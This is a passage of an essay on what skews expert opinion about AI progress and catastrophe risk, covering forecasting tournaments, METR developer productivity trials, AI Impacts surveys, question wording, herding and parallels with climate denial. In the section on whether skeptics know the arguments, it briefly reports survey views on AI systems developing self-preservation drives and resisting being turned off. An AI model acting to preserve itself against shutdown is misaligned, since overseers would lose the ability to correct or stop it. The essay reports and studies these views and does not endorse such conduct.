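Herd stresses that these are very rough estimates and invites readers to substitute their own. He calls the figures for framing a "pure wild guess" and mostly modeled the social factors on the individual ones. Without the framing and social factors, the typical thinker's confidence would be 66 percent instead of 86, so guesses account for more than half of the distortion.

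The factor for selecting evidence is doubtful too. Herd treats people's nearly two-to-one preference for agreeable evidence as nearly doubling the odds of the belief, but the effect depends on how much a person reads. If each article shifts the odds by 10 percent, someone who reads four favorable articles and two unfavorable ones inflates the odds by a factor of 1.2, while someone who reads forty and twenty inflates them by a factor of 6.7. Herd also concedes that experts usually know the main arguments on both sides, so their selection lies more in which arguments they take seriously.

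Herd applies the model to both sides. If the evidence justified 50 percent confidence, a typical worrier would be 86 percent sure of catastrophe and a typical skeptic 86 percent sure that none was coming. The model doesn't measure what the evidence justifies, so we can't use it to tell which of them is further from the truth, but it gives both a reason to be less confident. He suggests stating a range, such as 10 to 30 percent, instead of a single number, and says that the careful thinkers on both sides usually avoid extreme estimates.

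## Does working with AI every day make people underestimate its progress?

An engineer can underrate AI without wanting it to be weak. She may have spent the afternoon repairing code that a model broke, and that may be what comes to mind when someone asks her what AI will do in five years. If daily work affects people in this way, those who know AI best may be poor guides to its future. The argument has four steps:

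1. People who build or use AI every day see it fail many times a day.
2. Failures are vivid and improvement is gradual, so they remember the failures better.
3. They therefore judge future systems by the faults of present ones.
4. As a result, they underestimate progress more than equally capable people who see less of AI.

Wilbur Wright's pessimism about powered flight, described earlier, is the kind of mistake this proximity hypothesis predicts. But practitioners also hear about new methods early and know which improvements nobody has tried yet, so their forecasts might be more accurate than other people's. They may instead expect too much, because they are enthusiasts or have money at stake.

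Scored forecasts can help separate these possibilities. Suppose outsiders expect the best AI system to score 45 percent on some test next year, and the result is 60. If the proximity hypothesis is right, practitioners will have expected even less than outsiders, perhaps 30. If working with AI makes people better informed, they will have said close to 60, and if it makes them enthusiastic, perhaps 80. A practitioner who said 55 could be well informed or mildly enthusiastic. To find out which, we also need questions on which progress was disappointing, because only an enthusiast's forecasts will be too high on those.

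### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, as it explains in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. About half were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments. The others were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, who typically worked in academic departments, research labs or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and finally debated in mixed groups and forecast again.

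The two groups disagreed widely about the risks. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that, by 2100, a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. They disagreed most about AI. AI experts gave a 3 percent chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38 percent, according to *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, from the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Few participants changed their minds, although the organizers paid them for being persuasive.

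This gap doesn't show that working with AI changes people's estimates of its risks. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests a general view of how fragile the world is. The samples also differed in other ways. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the tournament, told 80,000 Hours in *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the superforecasters might know too little about the subject, or the experts might be biased toward high estimates.

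The short-term questions are more useful here because 38 of them now have answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports how much probability each group had given to four AI advances that later happened. Three are scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

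| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters, who were further from the technology, underestimated it more. This is the opposite of what the proximity hypothesis predicts. The same general improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, but none of them favors the hypothesis.

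Part of the experts' advantage probably came from hearing the news earlier. On 30 June 2022, around the time people were submitting their first forecasts, a Google model raised the best score on MATH from about 7 percent to 50 percent. The superforecasters initially thought a score above 55 percent by 2024 was unlikely, but they raised their forecasts considerably in the later round. Many of them may not have heard about the Google model when they began.

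The AI experts may also have forecast better because they were enthusiasts in a field that happened to move fast. Forecasts about climate technology, where progress was disappointing, support this explanation. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was only 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Two climate questions can't establish a general rule, and the climate experts are different people from the AI experts. But the pattern is a reason to doubt that superior knowledge fully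 explains the AI experts' better forecasts.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat a simple formula that extended current trends, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. Accuracy on these questions also did not correlate with any particular view of long-term risk. The experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks are therefore little reason to prefer their estimate of a 3 percent chance of extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

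### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

An earlier contest gives the proximity hypothesis some support. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group had helped create the MATH benchmark, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. At the time of the contest, the best system scored 6.9 percent on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, and the result was 50.3 percent. They also expected about 57 percent on MMLU, and the result was about 68. Progress was slower than they expected on only one benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can handle deliberately altered images.

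The forecasters expected a score of 52 percent on MATH by 2025. Steinhardt thought this was too high, and wrote at the time that he wasn't sure even the top of his own range would have reached it. He suspected that most of his colleagues expected less than he did, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because its problems were far beyond any existing system. These people worked with AI and apparently underestimated it more than the professional forecasters did, as the hypothesis predicts.

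*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress in this contest. The evidence about the experts is thinner than this suggests, because in the first year it consisted of Steinhardt's own surprise and his impressions of what colleagues thought. Google published the 50.3 percent score on the exact date the forecasts were for, and the forecasters would have looked much less wrong if it had come out a day later.

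In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and they were good. The MATH result was slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was somewhat above. The crowd on the public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well or slightly better, while the Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. But an analysis on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, found that Metaculus crowds underestimated progress on benchmarks in a tournament with cash prizes.

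Steinhardt offered two explanations for the experts' improvement. Experts who volunteer a forecast may be better at forecasting than those who don't, and he had earlier judged his colleagues by hallway conversations, not by careful predictions with money at stake. The second explanation would be compatible with a weaker version of the proximity hypothesis. Practitioners may think of a recent failure when they answer off the cuff, but look up how fast scores have been rising when they have to write down a probability. If so, a practitioner's passing remark that AI is nowhere near doing something deserves less weight than that person's considered forecast. But the evidence for this is one researcher's two forecasts and his memory of some conversations.

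### Developers who thought AI was helping

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI evaluator METR, tested whether people who use AI daily can judge the systems they already have. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, well-known software projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

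The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20 percent. Tasks actually took them 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI.

These people accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. According to the second step of the proximity hypothesis, such failures should have lowered their opinion of the tools. Yet they thought AI was helping when it was making them slower. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, although Becker and colleagues could not confirm this.

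The programmers were wrong about AI's overall effect, but their expectations about individual tasks were somewhat informative. Tasks they expected to take longer usually did, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most.

People who knew the projects less well were further off. After reading a detailed description of the trial, 34 economists predicted that AI would save 39 percent of the time, and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38 percent. Familiarity with the projects seems to have made the programmers somewhat less optimistic. The machine learning experts' knowledge of AI did not help them, as they were about as far off as the economists.

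The slowdown finding is now out of date. The programmers in that study used tools from early 2025 and knew their large, old projects extremely well. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February METR (2026) estimated that AI had cut the returning programmers' time by 18 percent and the new ones' by 4 percent, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect.

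Even these figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful, and METR considers the results very weak evidence of how large the gains are. It believes AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before. The first trial is still evidence that experienced users can be badly wrong about whether a tool is helping them.

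### Too high about today, too low about next year

From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work. METR (2026) reported in May that the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. On one version, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Those who used AI more reported larger gains. This doesn't fit the idea that frequent use makes people contemptuous of AI, but people who gain more from a tool also have more reason to use it.

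METR thinks some of the answers are too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR's tentative explanation is that the staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, but they may have corrected too much or had tasks less suited to AI.

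Respondents could be overestimating how much AI helps them now and underestimating how much it will help them next year. They reported that the value of their work with AI rose by about 54 percent in a year, from 1.3 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, but they expected it to rise by only 25 percent in the next. A respondent who puts the figure at 2 now and 2.5 next year would be making both errors if the true figures were 1.4 and 3. Critics who said she overrated AI's current value and critics who said she underrated its future value would then both be right. This is only a possibility, because nobody can check the forecast for 2027 yet.

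Results for 2025 were similarly mixed. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, analyzed 421 people's forecasts for that year. Nearly three quarters of them said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, FrontierMath (40 percent against a result of 40.7) and RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems. The forecasts were too high on a set of programming tasks (88 percent against 80.9) and too low on cybersecurity tasks (62 percent against 82). The forecasters also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion.

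The forecasters' benchmark predictions weren't consistently low, as they would have been if daily experience of AI's faults dominated people's forecasts. But the forecasters are a poor sample of people who build or use AI for a living. Most came through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They did underestimate revenue, but this doesn't clearly show that they underestimated AI's usefulness, because customers pay according to how much they think a tool helps them. If customers overrate that help, as the programmers in the first trial did, revenue can grow faster than the actual benefit.

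### Laboratory staff, academics and users

The word "expert" covers people with very different knowledge of AI. Staff at AI companies may use a model months before its release, and they often own shares in the company. One participant in the 2022 tournament declined to answer the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score long before the public did. A forecast based on such knowledge would be accurate without showing skill at prediction. Academic researchers seldom have early access, but they know the methods and may have less money at stake. Users such as the programmers in METR's trials know where a tool fails in their own work, but may know little about what its developers will try next.

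The studies don't separate these groups well enough to test the hypothesis on each. The tournament's experts included academics, lab researchers and people from think tanks, some of whom may rarely have used an AI system in 2022. Becker and colleagues averaged the predictions of company staff and academics together. METR's survey distinguished engineers from academics, but it measured their opinions of their own gains, not their accuracy. Also, only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. In large surveys of AI researchers, most of the questions are about events too far in the future for the answers to be scored yet.

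No published study seems to have compared company staff, academics, daily users and equally skilled outsiders on the same scored questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking how well different types of forecaster do on AI questions that resolve within two years, and METR wants to see surveys like its own inside the major AI companies. Even with those results, the groups would differ in many ways besides how often they see AI fail. Researchers could test the effect of daily use more directly by asking several hundred engineers to forecast next year's benchmark scores, assigning half of them at random to work with AI every day for three months, and then asking them all again. If the daily users lowered their forecasts, and the lower forecasts turned out to be less accurate, an engineer who spends an afternoon repairing broken code would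 have good reason to distrust what the experience seems to show about AI progress.

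## What most plausibly skews expert opinion on AI

Experts' daily work with AI might skew their opinions of it, but so might their reasons for choosing the field, their sources of income, their colleagues' views, and the questions that surveys ask. Researchers have measured some of these influences, while others are still guesses. Any assessment must first define who counts as an expert, because different groups give very different answers.

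### Who counts as an expert

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed machine learning researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 survey, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues the year before. They received 2,778 replies. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction, and the average was 9 percent. Yet 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

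AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median estimate of the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. The average was 18.3 percent, because about a quarter of respondents gave 25 percent or more. A journalist could accurately report either figure. Respondents answered before the attack on Hugging Face and the other events that alarmed people in 2026.

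Grace and colleagues collect results from other groups, which the table compares with their own 2023 survey:

| Group | What they were asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Existential risk specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 4.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 2% |
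| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | Whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century | 36% agreed |
| Computer science professors, 2023 | Where "we will land with AI in the end" | 72% optimistic, 17% pessimistic |

People can cite the first row to claim that experts fear extinction, or the last row to claim that they are optimistic. The two rows may be compatible, since a professor can be optimistic overall and still think there is a 5 percent chance of disaster.

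A looser definition of catastrophe makes experts look much more alarmed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. But the study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and a bad hurricane can cause a loss that large. The panel also included policy advisers and governance specialists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, so the study differs from the AI Impacts surveys in both its question and its respondents.

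Economists seldom appear as a separate group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, counts them as experts along with computer scientists and technologists. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) points out that the panel's median expert expects white-collar employment to grow 2 percent by 2030, while some industry leaders predict overall unemployment of at least 10 to 20 percent. A survey of executives alone might find a very different consensus about jobs.

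Staff at the leading AI companies are even harder to survey. They publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey, so its sample probably contains too few of them. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with 12 current and former employees. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. But Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety team members are overrepresented. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but not how common their view is.

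### Choosing a field because of what one already believes

Few people spend years building something they expect to do harm, so machine learning researchers probably start out more hopeful about AI than other people do. Safety researchers probably start out more worried.

AI experts were much more optimistic about AI than the public in surveys that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts who had presented or written papers for AI conferences. Among the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Forty-seven percent of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11 percent of the public. But majorities of both groups feared that the government would do too little to regulate AI.

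The gap could come from enthusiasts entering the field, from what people learn there, or from experts having more to gain. In the same survey, 76 percent of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. Pew's figures can't separate these causes. They are also little help in estimating p(doom), because people who are excited about AI often fear catastrophe too. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 48 percent of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad still gave extremely bad ones at least a 5 percent chance.

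Enthusiasm alone doesn't explain why experts expect faster progress than the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, people estimated when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80 percent success rate. The median estimate was 2037 for the public and 2030 for experts, but superforecasters, who did not choose a career in AI, gave an even earlier date of 2028.

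The contrast between safety researchers and everyone else in AI is even larger than the one Pew found. Field asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study, so the exact averages are unreliable. Still, a critic who knows an expert's group can make a good guess at the expert's opinion before hearing any reasons.

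### Who answers the surveys

The AI Impacts surveys had response rates of 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey. If so, the results exaggerate how worried the field is.

A modest difference in response rates would change the headline result. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. If people with that view had been twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, their share among everyone contacted would be about 41 percent, and the median estimate would be below 5 percent. Even if they had been only 1.4 times as likely to reply, the median would be just below 5 percent.

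AI Impacts did a good deal to keep people's views on AI from affecting whether they answered its survey. It paid respondents $50, sent several reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who opened the 2023 survey, 15 percent left without answering anything, and 95 percent of the rest finished it, so few can have quit over a question about extinction.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* offers a stronger reply. Some respondents said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so they probably didn't take the survey out of passion for the subject. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power was also 5 percent.

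That leaves researchers who refused because they think the subject is silly. A small, informal poll suggested that they might make up about 10 percent of those who did not reply, though Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, doubts there are that many. If the 10 percent figure is right and all of them put the danger below 5 percent, about 53 percent of the researchers contacted would still put it at 5 percent or more, assuming that everyone else who did not reply resembles the people who did. The critics could be right that the survey is skewed, but the skew would have to be larger than this to bring the median below 5 percent.

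AI Impacts also compared samples of people who did and did not reply. Industry researchers were 61 percent as common among those who replied, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as researchers in general. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found similar gaps in a survey from 2019. These gaps probably matter little, because industry researchers and academics gave the same median estimate of the chance of extinction in 2023, and seniority made little difference. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply. Those who did reply gave a median of 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for Europeans and North Americans, so their lower response rate makes the field look slightly less worried than it is.

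Earlier surveys gave people more reason to let their views decide whether they responded. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reprints the letter that the two sent to leading researchers for a survey in 2012 and 2013. The letter said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose subtitle was "Paths, Dangers, Strategies". People who thought the exercise "futile or misguided" could easily tell what the survey was for, although the letter urged them to reply anyway.

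### How much the wording matters

Wording has the best-measured effect, because the AI Impacts surveys assign different versions of a question at random. In 2023, some respondents were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and they gave this a 50 percent chance of happening by 2047. Others were asked the same about every *occupation*, and they gave it a 50 percent chance by 2116.

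An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. The dates experts forecast for these two milestones should therefore be close together, but in the earlier survey they were 69 years apart. In the 2024 survey they were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, still 56 years apart.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs first may make it harder to believe that machines could soon replace the people who do them. A critic who calls researchers complacent because they said 2116, or excitable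 because they said 2047, may be mistaking an effect of the questionnaire for a bias in the researchers.

Smaller changes in how a question is asked matter too. Some respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others gave the probability of this happening within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years, and their answers implied a 50 percent chance after 34 years.

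The questions about extinction gave more consistent results, with one exception. The median estimate was 5 percent for the chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power, but 10 percent for the chance that this would happen *because humans could not control AI*. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. People may have found the danger more believable once the question supplied a cause, just as the forecasters found a break in relations more believable when told that a Soviet invasion of Poland would come first.

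The difference is smaller than it looks, though. People like round numbers, so many answer either 5 or 10 percent. On the broader question, 47 percent of respondents answered at least 10 percent, and on the narrower one 51 percent did, just enough to move the median from 5 to 10. Chance could account for much of that difference. The same caution applies to the apparent doubling of researchers' fears between 2023 and 2024, because the share who answered at least 10 percent across all three versions of the question rose only from about 47 percent to 51 percent.

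Wording can have a far larger effect on people who think a danger is tiny. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points to an earlier survey by the institute in which different wording changed estimates of existential risk by a factor of 750,000. The respondents were college graduates, not experts, and they gave much lower estimates after seeing examples of the odds of rare events. Someone who thinks an event almost certainly won't happen may write "1 percent" when asked for a percentage, without meaning one chance in a hundred. This would inflate the lowest estimates in a survey but hardly affect someone who believes the risk is 20 percent. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but the AI Impacts surveys don't test this.

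Even a well-understood survey answer can be misreported. The institute's expert panel read three scenarios for AI in 2030 and predicted what share of panelists would say that each one best matched events. The institute first presented the average answers as the scenarios' probabilities. But a panelist who was certain of slow progress might still expect 23 percent of her colleagues to call it rapid. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute corrected its report after critics objected.

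### Whether skeptics know the arguments

People who worry about AI often say that machine learning researchers would worry too if they knew the arguments. Field's survey is the most direct evidence for this. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10 percent replied. Of the 111 participants, 63 percent had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI would pursue certain intermediate goals, such as preserving itself, whatever its final goal was. The same was true of 58 percent for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and of a third for the alignment problem itself.

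Field's two groups differ on several beliefs. Participants who expected future AIs to be tools without goals tended to think that people could always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated, and they wanted AGI sooner. Those who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The groups aren't completely separate. Of all participants, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

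People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent thought that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. He calls the link between familiarity and worry strong, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

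A correlation like this could arise in two ways. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers have read the safety literature, and 120 of them are worried, compared with 280 of the 800 who haven't read it. Perhaps 35 percent of both groups were worried to begin with, and the literature convinced another 50 of its readers. Or perhaps it convinced nobody, and 400 of the researchers were worried from the start. If 30 percent of those 400 read the literature, but only about 13 percent of the other 600 did, the numbers would be the same. Skeptics who haven't read the literature are missing something that would change some of their minds in the first case, but not in the second.

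Field tried to tell these apart with an experiment. He randomly assigned participants to read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news story about AI that did not mention extinction. The warnings had no clear effect on people's opinions. This is weak evidence against the idea that exposure changes minds, because only 87 people stayed to the last part of the survey and reading for a few minutes is not much like learning a field.

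The vocabulary test can also underestimate what participants understand, because someone can grasp an idea without knowing what the safety community calls it. For example, 51 percent of participants agreed that drives for self-preservation would emerge in advanced AIs, although most did not know the term for the theory that predicts this. The most concerned participants also had gaps in their knowledge. They knew slightly less about machine learning, and might revise their views if they knew more.

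Each side of the debate suspects the other of not knowing the relevant work. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55 percent of machine learning researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

### Money

Financial interest attracts more accusations than any other influence on experts, but there is little data on it. If salaries and shares made people dismiss the danger, researchers in industry should give lower estimates of it than academics. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, both groups gave a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction. Industry researchers gave extremely good outcomes only a slightly higher probability than academics did, 12.75 percent compared with 10 percent.

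This comparison is too crude to rule out bias in either group. "Industry" includes engineers at ordinary firms who own no shares in an AI company, and some professors have start-ups. People who become worried may also leave the industry, or stay because they are worried. Nanda told Palisade that he would quit if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong raised the charge of marketing against herself and encouraged viewers to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her.

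Money could bias the surveys as well as the experts' answers. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, funded the AI Impacts research. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please anyone because such funding has been easy to get, and that it paid much of the money to respondents as a way to reduce bias. Readers can check the surveys themselves, because the questions and anonymized answers are public.

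### Herding

Experts herd when they move toward one another's opinions without new evidence. A researcher may adopt a senior colleague's p(doom), as described earlier, or keep quiet about her own high estimate because people in her department would laugh. Herding pushes estimates toward whatever a researcher's circle already thinks, so it can produce either alarm or complacency.

It also makes a large survey less informative than it seems. Suppose any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*. Averaging *n* of their answers is then only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

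n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the average correlation between experts' errors, *r*, is 0.1, the average forecast of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey is about as reliable as that of ten independent experts. Surveying another 10,000 would hardly help. Nobody knows the value of *r* for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Herding would raise it, but so might reading the same papers, which can lead experts to the same mistakes even if they don't care what anyone else thinks.

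The surveys provide some evidence that AI researchers did not simply become more alarmed because their famous colleagues had. In the spring of 2023, two open letters about the dangers of AI and Hinton's departure from Google received wide publicity. Yet the average probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in the autumn of 2023. Answers in both years also varied widely, which they wouldn't if the whole field were copying a few leaders. But researchers in smaller groups could still be copying one another, and the averages would not show it.

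The panel of 272 experts used the Delphi method, which is meant to provide the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Panelists rate each risk anonymously, see how the others reasoned, and then revise their ratings. Anonymity removes the fear of ridicule, but panelists can still drift toward the majority. Organizers could measure this drift by showing some panelists only the reasons and others only the ratings. If those who saw only ratings moved just as far as those who saw only reasons, they would be deferring to their peers.

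### Ranking the distortions

The table ranks these influences by how strong the evidence is that they affect expert opinion. Ranking them by the size of their effects might give a different order.

| Influence | Which way it pushes estimates of the risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | Up or down; asking for percentages probably raises very low estimates | Shown by data, from random assignment |
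| Group membership | Up among safety researchers, probably down among those who build AI | Differences shown by data, but not their cause |
| Who answers | Up if unworried people refuse; slightly down because fewer Asian-educated researchers reply | Partly measured |
| Unfamiliarity with the arguments | Down among skeptics, if the arguments are good | A weak correlation with two explanations |
| Money | Up or down | Mostly inferred |
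| Herding | Toward the opinion of one's own circle | Mostly inferred |

Nobody can add these influences up to find their net direction. Most of them raise some experts' estimates and lower others', and the measurements are in years, points on a scale and percentages of different populations. Correcting for unfamiliarity would also require knowing whether the arguments for catastrophe are good, which the experts were supposed to help determine. Scored forecasts don't reveal a general tendency to correct for either. The forecasters who underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2025 also overestimated public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

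Changes in survey results over time are more trustworthy than any single result. When AI Impacts asks similar people the same question a year apart, a bias in the wording or the sample will usually affect both answers by about the same amount. The date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task moved from about 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. All of those dates may be wrong, but researchers clearly came to expect such machines sooner.

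## The same accusations over climate, nuclear power and genetically modified crops

People traded similar accusations over climate change, nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops. Nobody can yet check who is right about AI catastrophe, but much of the evidence in those earlier disputes is now available. Critics called those who warned of danger alarmists, and were called deniers or servants of industry in return. Some of these accusations were true, but measurements did far more to establish how large the dangers were.

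### Climate change and the charge of denial

The charge that money was behind climate denial is unusually well supported, because companies left written records. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) describes how a loose network of well-connected scientists challenged the evidence on smoking, acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. One tobacco company wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product". NYU's review of the book, also titled *Merchants of Doubt*, distinguishes industries that wanted to protect their business from free-market ideologues who feared that regulation would lead to socialism.

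Oil company records provide even more direct evidence. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 16 temperature forecasts that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63 and 83 percent proved accurate. On average, the 16 forecasts predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as forecasts by independent scientists. Meanwhile, the company publicly exaggerated the uncertainty and disparaged climate models.

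This is much stronger evidence than a shareholding. Someone who owns oil shares may honestly doubt that the planet is warming, but the company contradicted what its own scientists had told it. An outsider who saw the documents in 1985 would have had good reason to ignore the company's reassurances and give extra weight to its private forecasts, which went against its interests. But journalists only found the documents in 2015, when temperature records had already shown that the planet was warming, so they were more useful to people suing oil companies than to anyone studying the climate. Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have advised on some of those lawsuits, which is a reason to check their work against the company's documents and the temperature records, both of which are public.

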